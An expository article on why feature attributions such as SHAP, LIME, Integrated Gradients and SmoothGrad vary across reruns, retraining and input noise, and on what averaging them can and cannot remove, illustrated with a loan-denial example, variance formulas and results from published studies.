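# Averaging feature attributions to reduce the variance of explanations

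## Feature attributions, why they vary, and what averaging can remove

A feature attribution is a list of scores, one per input feature, meant to measure how much each feature contributed to a machine-learning model's output. Lenders, hospitals and public agencies use these scores to justify automated decisions, usually as a short ranked list of the features that mattered most. The scores are often hard to reproduce because they can change when someone slightly alters the input, reruns the explanation software or retrains the model. Researchers have responded by averaging many attributions into one more stable list.

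*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a credit-risk model that denies a loan to an applicant called Alice. One explanation of the denial ranks her credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration highest. A second run of the same software, on the same model and application, explains the same denial but ranks savings, checking account status and credit history highest. The two runs suggest different things for Alice to change before she reapplies.

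### Four ways to compute an attribution

The simplest attribution is a gradient, the rate at which the model's score changes when one feature moves slightly and the others stay fixed. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, computed it for every pixel of an image and displayed the magnitudes as a heatmap, called a saliency map. They reasoned that the weights of a linear model show which inputs matter, and that the gradient gives the weights of the linear function that approximates the network near a given image. But the gradient describes the model only near that input. Suppose a risk score rises from 0 to 1 as debt goes from 0 to 1 unit, then stays flat. For an applicant with 2 units of debt, the gradient is zero, even though debt accounts for the whole score.

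Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, used that same flat function to argue against plain gradients, and proposed Integrated Gradients as a repair. The method adds up the gradients along a straight line from a reference input x′ to the actual input x:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

With a reference debt of 0, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second. The integral is therefore 1/2 and the attribution is 2 × 1/2 = 1, the full rise. The feature scores always sum to F(x) − F(x′). The user has to supply the reference input. A black image is a common choice for pictures, but a loan application has no obvious equivalent.

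SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced, borrows from game theory. Imagine revealing Alice's features one at a time and recording how far the expected prediction moves at each step. The size of a step depends on the order, so SHAP averages over all orders. With d features, and v(S) for the expected prediction when only the features in the set S are known, the score is

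φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)], summed over every set S that leaves out i.

A model needs a value for every feature, so the software usually fills in the unrevealed ones from background data, a sample of other applicants. For a linear model, a feature's SHAP value is its weight times its distance from the background mean. If each point of debt-to-income ratio adds 0.04 to the predicted log-odds of default, and Alice's ratio is 45 against a background mean of 30, the ratio's SHAP value is 0.04 × 15 = 0.6. Against a background of approved applicants with a mean of 25, it is 0.8. Both values are correct because, as Hwang and colleagues stress, the background is part of the definition of what SHAP estimates. For complicated models with d features, the exact value for each feature is a sum over 2^(d−1) sets of the other features, so general-purpose SHAP software estimates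 it by sampling.

LIME, introduced by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) in *Why Should I Trust You?*, fits a simple model to the complicated one. It generates random variations of Alice's application, collects the model's prediction for each, gives more weight to variations close to the original, and fits a linear model with only a few non-zero coefficients, which are the attribution. Ribeiro and colleagues expected the weighting to make LIME fairly robust to sampling noise, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) argued that LIME explanations carry uncertainty that users should not overlook.

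### Measuring disagreement

Spearman rank correlation compares two complete rankings. With n features and no ties, it equals 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a feature's two ranks. It is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed rankings. The correlation can be misleadingly high. If the top two of ten features swap places and the others keep their ranks, it is still about 0.99.

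Top-k overlap is the fraction of the k highest-ranked features that two lists have in common. It is zero for Alice's two top-3 lists. Hwang and colleagues use a variant called the Jaccard index, which divides the number of shared features by the number of distinct features across both lists. Two top-3 lists with two features in common score 2/4 on the Jaccard index and 2/3 on top-k overlap.

The flip rate is how often two features swap order between independent runs. If income outranks the debt ratio in a fraction p of runs, two independent runs disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is 0.18 at p = 0.9. The maximum is 1/2, reached when both orders are equally likely. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) derive this value for a pair of interchangeable features in *The Attribution Impossibility*.

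### Five sources of variation

Small changes to the input are one source of variation. Two applications that differ by a few dollars of income may get nearly the same prediction but quite different gradients, because the slope of a complex model can change sharply over a short distance. Simonyan and colleagues averaged each saliency map over ten cropped and mirrored versions of the image. A later method, SmoothGrad, averages gradients over copies of the input with random noise added.

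Alice's two lists differ because of the explainer's own random sampling. SHAP software draws background rows and sets of features at random, and LIME draws random variations of the input. Some combinations of model and explainer avoid this sampling. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) notes that SHAP for logistic regression always returns the same explanation for the same model, so any variation in the explanations must come from the models.

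Training also adds randomness. A seed fixes choices such as a neural network's starting weights, and a new seed can produce a model of similar accuracy that relies on different features. Caraker and colleagues give the example of a credit model that uses annual income and debt-to-income ratio, which tend to be strongly correlated in lending data. Over twenty retrainings, income can rank as the most important feature about half the time and the debt ratio the other half. In gradient-boosted trees (models that add many small decision trees in sequence), this happens because the first tree captures much of the signal the two features share through whichever one it picks, so later trees have less to gain from the other.

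The training data matters too, since a different sample of past borrowers would have given the bank a different model even with the same seed. The data also seems to affect whether the training seed or the explainer's sampling causes more disagreement between explanations. Hwang and colleagues varied the two separately on four datasets. Changing the seed generally caused more disagreement on the two small datasets, with 392 and 988 records, while rerunning the explainer caused more on the two with about 45,000. They could not fully control the explainer's internal randomness, so the split is approximate.

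Finally, attributions vary with the choice of method. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks in which the median Spearman correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. It traces much of this disagreement to assumptions built into the methods, such as what it means for a feature to be absent. An average over reruns of one method usually has a well-defined target, but it is not clear that an average over different methods has one.

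### Three possible estimands

Statisticians call the quantity that an estimate is meant to approximate its estimand. An average of loan explanations could have at least three.

An explanation can describe what the deployed model does. Alice needs this kind because a particular model has refused her, and she needs to know what would change its output. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) tested this on loans from the LendingClub website with two versions of SHAP. The "interventional" version fills in absent features without regard to the known ones, so a feature the model never uses scores zero. The "observational" version takes account of correlations in the data, so an unused feature can get a nonzero score if it is correlated with features the model uses. They ranked each applicant's features by each version and reset up to ten of them, one by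 one, to the average. Following the interventional ranking lowered the predicted risk of default far more.

Another estimand is the expected explanation over the distribution of models that a training procedure generates. Golchian and Wright (2025) define it in *Imputation Uncertainty in Interpretable Machine Learning Methods* and estimate it by averaging explanations over models fitted to different training sets. Caraker and colleagues call a similar goal "population-level explanation", a slightly confusing name because the population consists of models.

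The remaining estimand is how income and debt relate to default in the population of borrowers, regardless of any model. Scientists often want to estimate relationships of this kind. Chen and colleagues took real gene-expression data from leukaemia patients, simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, and trained a model that tends to pick one gene from each correlated group. The observational version recovered more of the 40 genes, the reverse of the loan result.

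The same average can suit one of these purposes but not another. Suppose a bank trains twenty equally accurate models, of which ten rely only on income and ten only on the debt ratio, and each model gives the feature it uses an attribution of 1 for Alice. The average gives both features 0.5. This fairly summarizes the training procedure, although no single model uses both features. If the deployed model is one of the income models, the average is misleading for Alice, because paying down her debt would not change the model's prediction. Equal attributions may be a sensible description of borrowers if the two features carry the same information, but the average cannot establish that they do.

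Golchian and Wright decompose the expected squared error of an explanation, measured against the true relationship, into the squared bias of the learning procedure plus the variance across fitted models. Averaging over fits reduces the variance but not the bias. If all twenty models fail to capture an interaction between income and loan size, their average will also fail to capture it.

Averaging reruns of an explainer on one model removes even less of the error in conclusions about the population. *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* (2022) gives an example in which a researcher estimates a curve showing how students' mathematics grades vary with their Portuguese grades. It computes one interval for the error in estimating the curve from a fixed model and another that also includes the model's own error, which accounts for most of the uncertainty.

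### How much variance an average removes

Take M attributions of the same feature, each with variance s², and let every pair have correlation r. The variance of their sum has M variance terms, each s², and M(M − 1) covariance terms, each r·s². Dividing by M² gives the variance of the mean:

Var(mean) = [M·s² + M(M − 1)·r·s²] / M² = r·s² + (1 − r)·s²/M

Only the second term shrinks as M grows. With s² = 1, r = 0.3 and M = 10, the variance is 0.3 + 0.07 = 0.37, compared with 0.10 if the attributions were uncorrelated. Averaging 100 attributions lowers it to 0.307, and no number of attributions can lower it below 0.3. Averaging can therefore reduce the variance by at most 0.70, and ten attributions are enough to reduce it by 0.63.

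Averaging over seeds does not remove the variation due to the training set. Each attribution is the sum of a constant, a part D that depends on which borrowers are in the data, and a part that depends on the seed. If the bank retrains ten times on one dataset, the seed parts differ and largely cancel in the mean, but D is the same in all ten models, so averaging does not reduce it. The variance of D across possible datasets is r·s², the term without M.

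The bank cannot detect this problem from its own results. Its ten attributions have a variance of 0.7, so it would estimate a standard error of √(0.7/10), or about 0.26, for their mean. But across the datasets the bank might have drawn, the mean has a standard deviation of √0.37, or about 0.61. The smaller figure is correct for what this procedure yields on this dataset, but it is much too small for any claim about the procedure in general or about borrowers.

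Drawing new data would solve the problem, but new data is rarely available, so researchers usually resample the existing records. The resampled training sets overlap, so their models remain correlated. Golchian and Wright therefore multiply the observed variance between k fits by (1/k + c) instead of 1/k, where c is the size of the test set divided by that of the training set. This correction comes from earlier work on comparing learning algorithms. In the formula for the variance of the mean, c equals r/(1 − r), where r is the correlation between fits, so choosing c amounts to guessing r. With 15 fits and an 80/20 split, the correction raises the estimated variance nearly fivefold, from 0.067 to 0.317 times the observed variance. In their simulations, confidence intervals without the correction generally covered the target far less often than the nominal 95%. The correction rests on strong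 assumptions that often fail in practice, so it is better treated as a rough adjustment.

### Equally accurate models

The variance formula treats differences between attributions as noise around a single value, which may be wrong for retrained models. The Rashomon set is the set of models whose accuracy is within a chosen tolerance of the best model's, or of a reference model's. It is named after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film, and the statistician Leo Breiman brought the idea into modelling in 2001. If the best credit model is right 85% of the time and the tolerance is one percentage point, the set includes every model that is right at least 84% of the time.

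Model multiplicity is the existence of equally accurate models that differ in their predictions or in the features they rely on. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2025) defines it with two thresholds: two models perform within a small tolerance of each other on every chosen performance measure, but differ by more than a set amount on something else, such as their attributions. The paper distinguishes multiplicity from statistical variance, which is a model's sensitivity to the sample of training data. Multiplicity also covers differences that come from developers' choices, and it excludes models too inaccurate to deploy. Retraining with new seeds may produce models outside the Rashomon set, so anyone who averages over retrained models to describe that set has to check their accuracy first.

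The bank's ten income models and ten debt-ratio models are an example of multiplicity. Their attributions differ because the models themselves differ, and the bank could equally well have deployed any of them. Training a hundred more would make the average more stable but wouldn't bring the two groups' attributions closer together.

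## Averaging repeated runs of SHAP or LIME on one model

Suppose the bank keeps the model that refused Alice and only reruns SHAP on her application. Every run estimates the same scores, the ones she would get if the software used all the training data as background and every possible set of known features. Differences between runs are sampling error, and averaging is a sensible way to reduce it. Averaging is less straightforward for LIME, mainly because LIME usually selects a few features before scoring them.

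### Pooling background samples

A SHAP score is a weighted sum of differences in v(S), and v(S) is itself an average of predictions over the background rows. The software could therefore compute a separate list of scores for each background row and average the lists at the end. Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, proved that this gives the same answer. Let φ(z) be Alice's scores when row z alone fills in the missing features. If each of R runs draws K rows and sums over all sets of features exactly, the average of the runs is

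(1/R) Σᵣ [(1/K) Σₖ φ(zᵣₖ)] = (1/RK) Σᵣ Σₖ φ(zᵣₖ)

The right-hand side is the result of one run on the pooled R·K rows, counting a row twice if two runs drew it. In the earlier linear model, with a weight of 0.04 and a debt-to-income ratio of 45, backgrounds with mean ratios of 28 and 32 give scores of 0.68 and 0.52. Their average, 0.60, is also the score for the pooled mean of 30.

If the rows are independent draws and φ(z) has variance σ² across them, the average over R runs of K rows each has variance σ²/(RK). Five runs of 100 rows are therefore as precise as one run of 500, and they require the same number of model evaluations. One run is enough to estimate the error, because the spread of φ(z) within it gives a standard error. Merrick and Taly did this for a model of hourly bike rentals. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of the hour of day ran from −36 to 15 rentals with 100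 background rows, and from 0.0 to 5.1 with the full test set as background.

The hour's small final score is accurate but a little misleading. The hour had the largest score of any feature against more than 60% of individual background rows, but its positive and negative scores mostly cancelled out. More sampling would not change this, because the cancellation is part of what SHAP estimates.

### When SHAP also samples coalitions

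A coalition is a set of features that SHAP treats as known. With many features, the software has to sample coalitions as well as background rows. Some estimators are unbiased, meaning that their expected result is the exact score. The average of their runs still converges to that score if every run draws new coalitions and a new background. If all the runs share one background of 100 rows, averaging removes only the error from sampling coalitions. The error from those 100 rows remains because it is the same in every run, just as training-set error remains after averaging over seeds.

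Kernel SHAP, the version of SHAP that Lundberg and Lee proposed for arbitrary models, is harder to analyse. It estimates the scores by regression, and its solution multiplies the inverse of an estimated matrix by an estimated vector. The average of several such solutions generally differs from the solution of one regression on all the coalitions, so the pooling identity no longer holds exactly. Averaging would also not remove any bias in the individual runs. In *Improving KernelSHAP*, Covert and Lee (2020) could prove only that the estimate converges as the number of coalitions grows. They ran Kernel SHAP 250 times on one prediction from a census income dataset and found that almost all of its error was variance. An unbiased version they derived had much higher variance. Averaging Kernel SHAP runs should therefore work well in practice, although one longer run with the same total number of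 coalitions seems safer.

### How often repeated runs disagree

The most detailed measurements come from Hwang and colleagues. In their "dual-seed protocol", they varied the seed for training and model selection separately from the seed for drawing background rows. They trained decision trees, random forests, gradient-boosted trees and two kinds of neural network on four tabular datasets. Each explanation used 100 background rows, a common choice in SHAP's tutorials. Five seeds gave ten pairs of runs per test case.

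The table gives the disagreement between explainer runs for the FT-Transformer, a neural network for tabular data, with randomly drawn backgrounds.

| Dataset | Records | Features | Pairs of runs with different top-3 sets | Pairs with a different top feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 988 | 16 | 28% | 4.4% |
| Diabetes | 392 | 8 | 30% | 5.9% |
| ACS Income | 45,960 | 8 | 24% | not given |
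| Give Me Some Credit | 45,000 | 10 | 49% | 42.9% |

On the first two datasets, most changes involve the second or third place. On Give Me Some Credit, where the task is to predict serious late payment, the most important feature differed among the five runs for 67.7% of people.

Averaging explainer runs is likely to help most on the large datasets, where retraining generally caused less disagreement than rerunning the explainer. On the small datasets, retraining generally caused more of the disagreement, and averaging explainer runs would not reduce that part.

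Hwang and colleagues also measured the Euclidean distance between two lists of scores, and the same explanations looked stable by this measure. They compared distances with randomized baselines to judge whether they were large. For Euclidean distance, the baseline was the typical distance between two random divisions of a fixed total score among the features. For rankings, it was the typical distance between two random perturbations of one shared ranking. The share of pairs above the Euclidean baseline rounded to 0% for every dataset and model. By rank-biased overlap, which compares whole rankings but weights the top more heavily, 23–42% of pairs exceeded the baseline for three of the five models on Give Me Some Credit.

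The contrast is real but partly depends on the thresholds. For ten features, their formula puts the lowest Euclidean baseline at about 0.125, while a sampled explanation typically differs from one using the full background by only around 0.01. The top-3 baseline is so low that replacing a single feature exceeds it, so the top-3 percentages count every change of membership. A more robust conclusion is that features with nearly equal scores swap places after tiny changes, so someone who reads only the ranking will see instability that they might reasonably ignore if they also read the scores.

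A confident prediction can still have an unstable explanation. Explanations generally varied more for predicted probabilities between 0.4 and 0.6 than for those above 0.9 or below 0.1, but the reverse was true for several models on Give Me Some Credit. Alice's model gave her a 94% probability of being a bad credit risk, yet no two of the five runs had the same set of top three features, and no feature was in the top three in more than three runs. Her case is extreme. For the median German Credit applicant, three features were in the top three in at least four runs.

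Averaging Alice's five runs would not settle whether her savings or her credit amount ranks higher. Her savings had a median score of 0.055 and her credit amount 0.042, a gap of 0.013. But the score for credit amount ranged from 0.018 to 0.088, which suggests a standard deviation of about 0.03 per run, and the score for savings varied about half as much. The difference between two five-run averages would then have a standard error of about 0.015, which is larger than the gap. On these rough figures, it would take nearly 30 runs to make the gap twice its standard error.

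### The cost of more runs

Hwang and colleagues needed about 24 hours on a single NVIDIA L40S GPU to run the 9,000 test cases in the Give Me Some Credit dataset once, or roughly 10 seconds per explanation. Five runs took five times as long. At that rate, thirty runs would take about five minutes for one disputed loan, but about a month for all 9,000 cases.

The returns also diminish. Increasing the background from 100 to 1,600 rows reduced the share of pairs with different top-3 sets from 49% to 19%. Because this dataset has only ten features, Kernel SHAP could evaluate all 1,024 coalitions, so the pooling identity applies. Averages of sixteen 100-row runs should therefore disagree about as often as single 1,600-row runs.

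On German Credit, about 9–13% of pairs of runs still had different top-3 sets for the neural networks when every run used all 790 training rows as the background. The likely cause is coalition sampling, since the software evaluated at most 1,024 of 65,536 coalitions. On Diabetes, where it evaluated every coalition, disagreement between runs with the full background rounded to zero. The usual advice, as in *An empirical study of the effect of background data size* (2022), is to use as large a background as computation allows. This is sound, but a user with more than a dozen or so features also needs to evaluate more coalitions.

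### Repeatable estimates of a different quantity

SHAP users can also get repeatable results by using a few representative points as background instead of the full training data. The K-Means option groups the training rows into clusters and uses the cluster centres. These centres barely change between runs, so the explanations barely change either. But the model's prediction for a cluster centre can differ from its average prediction for the rows in that cluster, which can make the explanations less accurate.

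Suppose a risk score rises from 0 to 1 as debt goes from 0 to 1 unit, then stays flat. Three background applicants with debts of 0, 1 and 2 have scores of 0, 1 and 1, with a mean of 2/3, so an applicant with a debt of 2 gets a SHAP value of 1 − 2/3 = 1/3. If the background is instead the centre of the three, a debt of 1 with a score of 1, the same applicant gets a SHAP value of 1 − 1 = 0. Every rerun against that centre would return 0, so averaging the reruns would also give 0 rather than 1/3.

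Hwang and colleagues found large differences of this kind when they compared each explanation on Give Me Some Credit with one that used the full training background. For the decision tree, the top-3 set differed from the full-background one in 89% of comparisons when the background came from K-Means, and in 6% when it came from random rows. Across all five models, the K-Means figure ranged from 78% to 90%. Hwang and colleagues call this a different estimand rather than an error, which is fair if someone wants a comparison with typical applicants. But it is a bias if the goal is the ordinary SHAP values, and high agreement between runs would not reveal it.

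### LIME with feature selection

By default, LIME explains predictions on tabular data by selecting a few features and then fitting coefficients for those alone. In *S-LIME*, Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021) explained one breast-cancer prediction 100 times, drawing 1,000 random variations of the input and selecting five features each time. Only three features appeared in every run.

The average of such explanations usually has more than five non-zero features, so it loses the brevity that feature selection was meant to provide. It also converges to the wrong values if the user wants the explanation LIME would give with unlimited variations. Suppose credit history is slightly more relevant than loan duration for the last place on Alice's list. With 1,000 variations per run, LIME selects credit history 60% of the time and duration 40%, and gives whichever it selects a coefficient of 0.1. Over many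 runs, the average coefficients tend to 0.06 and 0.04. A single run with enough variations would almost always select credit history, giving coefficients of 0.1 and 0.

Zhou and colleagues therefore increase the number of variations within a run. Whenever LIME is about to select a feature, their method tests whether the leading candidate would still rank above the runner-up on a fresh sample, and draws more variations if the answer is unclear. They tried it on a neural network that predicts sepsis from 600 inputs per patient. For one patient, the average Jaccard index between the first features selected in different runs rose from 0.37 to 1.0. The comparison somewhat favors the new method, which could use up to 100,000 variations, while ordinary LIME used 1,000. The method needs that upper limit because no sample size can separate two features that matter equally.

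Averaging is more natural for images, where LIME scores regions of the picture and users often see only a colour showing whether each region counts for or against the prediction. Lee, Braines and colleagues (*Developing the sensitivity of LIME for better machine learning explanation*, 2019) averaged the weights from repeated runs on a classifier that detects people holding guns. Regions with large weights were consistent between runs, while those with small weights switched colour. Much of the apparent instability arose because the display gave a weight near zero the same colour as a large one.

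### Credible intervals and tests of rankings

A user can also estimate the explainer's error from one run instead of repeating it. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, developed versions of LIME and Kernel SHAP that treat each model prediction as a linear explanation plus random error. This let them derive a 95% credible interval for each score, a range that should contain the score with 95% probability. They computed intervals from 100 perturbed inputs and checked whether these contained the scores computed from 10,000. Across thirteen sets of tabular and image data, the LIME intervals did so 91–97% of the time and the SHAP intervals 88–98%.

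These intervals cover only the error from using too few perturbations. They shrink towards zero as the sample grows, even if a linear explanation describes the model badly, and they don't show how a retrained model would behave. They are still useful for planning how many perturbations to use. The required number grows with the inverse square of the interval's width, so halving the width takes about four times as many. For images of the digit 4, the number needed ranged from 200 to 20,000, depending on the image and the precision Slack and colleagues asked for, so any fixed number of reruns would be too many for some images and too few for others.

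Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, test whether the ranking of features is right, which an interval for each score doesn't directly show. On the German Credit dataset, at a 5% error rate, they could not confirm even the top feature for over a quarter of the applicants they examined. Their sampling method, StableSHAP, uses extra computation only on features whose order is unclear, and the sample size it needs grows with the inverse square of the gap between two scores. They also warn against repeatedly testing a growing sample and stopping as soon as the ranking looks significant, because this raises the error rate. The same caution applies to averaging more runs until the list stops changing.

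### Better estimators

Some recent estimators reduce the error by much more than a few extra runs would. Covert and Lee proposed a simple improvement for Kernel SHAP, which is to evaluate every sampled coalition together with its complement, the set of all other features. Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026) explain why this works in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*. Any value function v can be split into an "even" part, which takes the same value on a coalition and its complement, and an "odd" part, which changes sign. The even part's contributions cancel in pairs in the Shapley formula, so it adds only noise to an estimate, and pairing removes that noise.

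The paper's own estimator, OddSHAP, fits only the odd part and includes interactions between features. On a health dataset with 79 features and a budget of 5,864 evaluations, its mean squared error was 0.000058, against 0.0035 for permutation sampling, a standard unbiased method. Averaging runs of an unbiased method divides its mean squared error by the number of runs, so permutation sampling would need about 60 runs to match OddSHAP. OddSHAP had the best average rank across eight datasets, although other methods beat it on some of them.

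These methods address coalition sampling but not the choice of background rows. *Efficient and Accurate Explanation Estimation with Distribution Compression* (2024) proposes choosing a small set of background rows that closely matches the full data, instead of drawing them at random. Hwang and colleagues tested this with 100 rows. The share of pairs with different top features fell from 42.9% to 32.0% on Give Me Some Credit, but rose slightly to 4.9% on German Credit and 7.3% on Diabetes.

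## Averaging gradients over noisy copies of an input

Averaging SHAP runs reduces the error from random sampling. Computing a gradient involves no random sampling, so the same model and image always produce the same saliency map. Averaging over noisy copies of the image instead replaces the gradient at one point with an average of the gradients at nearby points. This helps if the differences between those gradients are meaningless, but it loses information if the model depends on them.

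### The SmoothGrad procedure

Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, started from a common complaint about saliency maps, which is that they highlight scattered pixels with no obvious connection to the object in the picture. Their method adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, computes the gradient of the class score at the noisy image, repeats this n times with fresh noise, and averages the n gradients pixel by pixel:

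SG(x) = (1/n) Σₖ ∇f(x + εₖ), with each εₖ drawn from N(0, σ²I)

Smilkov and colleagues conjectured that the scattered pixels come from partial derivatives that fluctuate sharply with small changes in the input. Most image classifiers use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. The class score of such a network is therefore made of many linear pieces, and nothing in ordinary training makes the slope vary smoothly from one piece to the next. As evidence, they gradually added a small amount of random noise to an image and plotted the derivatives for a single pixel along the way. The start and end images looked identical to a person, and the model classified every image in between correctly, but the derivatives changed a lot, even relative to the largest derivative in the image.

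This example shows that such fluctuations exist, but not that they cause the visual noise in general. Smilkov and colleagues called their case a plausibility argument and noted that SmoothGrad might work for another reason, such as noise affecting some textures more than others.

SmoothGrad's developers chose its settings by eye. For Inception v3, trained on ImageNet photographs, noise with a standard deviation σ of 10–20% of the range of pixel values seemed to best balance the sharpness of the map against preserving the structure of the image, although the best σ varied between images. Averaging more than 50 noisy copies made little visible difference. The developers considered quantitative evaluation of saliency maps an unsolved problem, so they inspected the maps for 200 randomly chosen images to see whether the highlights fell on the object. SmoothGrad's maps looked consistently more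 coherent than those from raw gradients or Integrated Gradients, and the benefit was largest for objects on a uniform background.

Visual coherence is weak evidence of what the model relies on. A viewer expects a map to highlight the object, and will prefer one that does even if the classifier relies on the background. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) nevertheless keeps these settings, with noise of 5–20% and about 50 samples, and describes it as still uncertain whether the noise in raw maps reflects real features of the model.

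### The gradient of a smoothed model

SmoothGrad has a precise estimand. Let f_σ(x) = E[f(x + ε)] be the smoothed model, whose output is the average of the original model's outputs over noisy copies of x. For any fixed ε, moving x by a small amount moves x + ε by the same amount, so the derivative of f(x + ε) with respect to x is ∇f(x + ε). Taking expectations of both sides gives

∇f_σ(x) = E[∇f(x + ε)]

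SmoothGrad's average approaches the right-hand side as n grows. Sarpong and Commey describe the signed average as an exact gradient of a different model. It therefore keeps the properties of gradients, such as being identical for two networks that compute the same function. It also keeps their limitations. The scores are slopes, and they do not generally add up to the prediction.

The derivation swaps an expectation and a derivative. This is valid for ordinary neural networks, including those with ReLU units, because the noisy input has zero probability of landing exactly on a point where the network isn't differentiable. The swap fails for models whose output jumps. A decision tree has a gradient of zero everywhere except at its jumps, so SmoothGrad would return zero for every feature, even though the gradient of the smoothed tree is generally nonzero.

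Smilkov and colleagues also averaged Integrated Gradients over noisy copies. With a fixed reference input x′, the scores for each copy sum to f(x + ε) − f(x′), so the averaged scores sum to f_σ(x) − f(x′). The averaged scores therefore account for the smoothed model's prediction, f_σ(x), which can differ from the prediction the user wants to explain, f(x).

Seo, Choe and colleagues (2018), in *Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative*, argued that SmoothGrad does not smooth the gradient at all. They expanded the average as a Taylor series and found the original gradient plus a series of higher-order derivatives, with no separate term for smoothing. A 2024 review, Wang, Zhang and colleagues' *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, repeats this conclusion. But it seems to be a misreading, because the whole series is the smoothing. With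 one feature, the series is

f′ + (σ²/2)·f‴ + (σ⁴/8)·f⁽⁵⁾ + …

If the slope f′ is a wave, cos(kx), then each further pair of derivatives multiplies it by −k², and the series becomes

cos(kx) × [1 − (kσ)²/2 + (kσ)⁴/8 − …] = cos(kx) × exp(−(kσ)²/2)

This is the same wave with a smaller height. Waves that are short compared with σ almost vanish, while long ones survive nearly intact.

### Fine ripples and sharp thresholds

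Suppose a model has one input x between 0 and 1 and the output f(x) = x + 0.1·sin(50x). The sine term never changes the output by more than 0.1, but it makes the slope, 1 + 5·cos(50x), vary between −4 and 6. An attribution based on the raw gradient could therefore be strongly positive at one input and strongly negative at another only 0.06 away.

With noise of σ = 0.1, or 10% of the input range, kσ is 50 × 0.1 = 5, so the wave shrinks to exp(−12.5), or about 0.000004, of its original size. The expected slope at every input is 1 to four decimal places, matching the slope of the underlying line.

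The estimate from 50 samples is much less exact. The gradients at the noisy copies have a variance of about 5²/2 = 12.5 and a standard deviation of 3.5, so their mean has a standard error of 3.5/√50, or 0.5. About 95% of runs would give a slope between 0 and 2. Reducing the standard error to 0.1 would take 1,250 samples. The advice to stop at 50 is based on how maps look. Because the eye averages over neighbouring pixels, a map's appearance is little guide to the precision of any single score.

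Now suppose a lender's model really does use a threshold. Its risk score is 0 for debt-to-income ratios up to 0.40, rises linearly to 1 at 0.41, and stays at 1 above that. Alice's ratio is 0.45, so her raw gradient is 0, while an applicant at 0.405, in the middle of the ramp, has a gradient of 100. The table gives the expected SmoothGrad score at several noise levels.

| Noise σ | Rippled line, any input | Threshold, ratio 0.405 | Threshold, ratio 0.45 (Alice) |
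|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (raw gradient) | −4 to 6 | 100 | 0 |
| 0.01 | −3.4 to 5.4 | 38 | 0.0 |
| 0.05 | 0.8 to 1.2 | 8.0 | 5.3 |
| 0.1 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 3.6 |
| 0.2 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.9 |

Adding enough noise to remove the ripple also flattens the threshold. At σ = 0.1, the applicant on the ramp and Alice have nearly the same score, although a tiny change in the ratio matters enormously for the applicant on the ramp and not at all for Alice. Averaging treats the ripple and the threshold identically because its effect depends only on their width. It therefore can't determine which is noise and which is signal, and that judgement has to be made separately.

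For Alice, the smoothed slope is positive, which correctly indicates that a lower ratio could help her, whereas the raw gradient does not reflect the threshold at all. But the smoothed slope is a poor guide to how much she needs to lower her ratio. A slope of 3.6 implies that cutting the ratio by 0.05 would lower her score by 0.18, but that cut would actually lower her score from 1 to 0, and a cut of 0.01 would not change it.

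Sampling error is also worse here than for the ripple. Only 3.6% of Alice's noisy copies land on the ramp, where the gradient is 100, and the rest have a gradient of 0. With 50 copies, the standard error is 2.6, and there is a 16% chance that no copy lands on the ramp and SmoothGrad returns 0.

A user can partly check for this problem by also averaging the model's predictions over the noisy copies and comparing the result with the original prediction. For Alice, the smoothed model gives a risk score of about 0.67, while the lender's model gives 1. A gap that large suggests that the attribution describes a noticeably different function. A small gap is less informative, since the rippled line and its smoothed version never differ by more than 0.1 but have very different slopes.

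### The equivalence with a version of LIME

The smoothed gradient can also be written without any gradients. Write the smoothed model as an integral over possible noisy inputs u, where p is the density of the noise:

f_σ(x) = ∫ f(u) p(u − x) du

Here x appears only in the density. Differentiating a Gaussian density p(u − x) with respect to x multiplies it by (u − x)/σ², so

∇f_σ(x) = E[ε·f(x + ε)]/σ² = cov(a, f(a))/σ², where a = x + ε

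For continuous models like neural networks, the average gradient over noisy copies of an input is E[∇f(x + ε)]. By Stein's lemma, each feature's component of this average equals the covariance between that feature's noisy values and the model's outputs, divided by the variance of the noise.

A covariance divided by a variance is also the slope of a least-squares line, which suggests a connection with LIME. Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, proved it for a variant they call C-LIME, for continuous features. C-LIME draws Gaussian perturbations around the input, queries the model on each, and fits a linear function wᵀa + b by ordinary least squares. With unlimited samples, it minimises

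E[(wᵀa + b − f(a))²]

Setting the derivative with respect to b to zero gives b = E[f(a)] − wᵀx. Substituting this into the condition for w gives σ²w = cov(a, f(a)), so the coefficients w equal cov(a, f(a))/σ², which is also SmoothGrad's expected output.

The result does not carry over to LIME as people normally use it. C-LIME leaves out the feature selection, distance weighting and binning of continuous features that LIME does by default for tabular data. Agarwal and colleagues also state the theorem for any function, which is slightly too strong. For example, if a decision tree's output jumps from 0 to 1 at a ratio of 0.40, C-LIME with σ = 0.1 gives Alice's ratio a coefficient of about 3.5, while SmoothGrad gives it 0.

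The equivalence is still useful because it shows that both methods summarize the model's behaviour in a neighbourhood with a single linear function, so neither can reveal that the model is nonlinear there. It also offers a way to get smoothed gradients from a model that returns only predictions.

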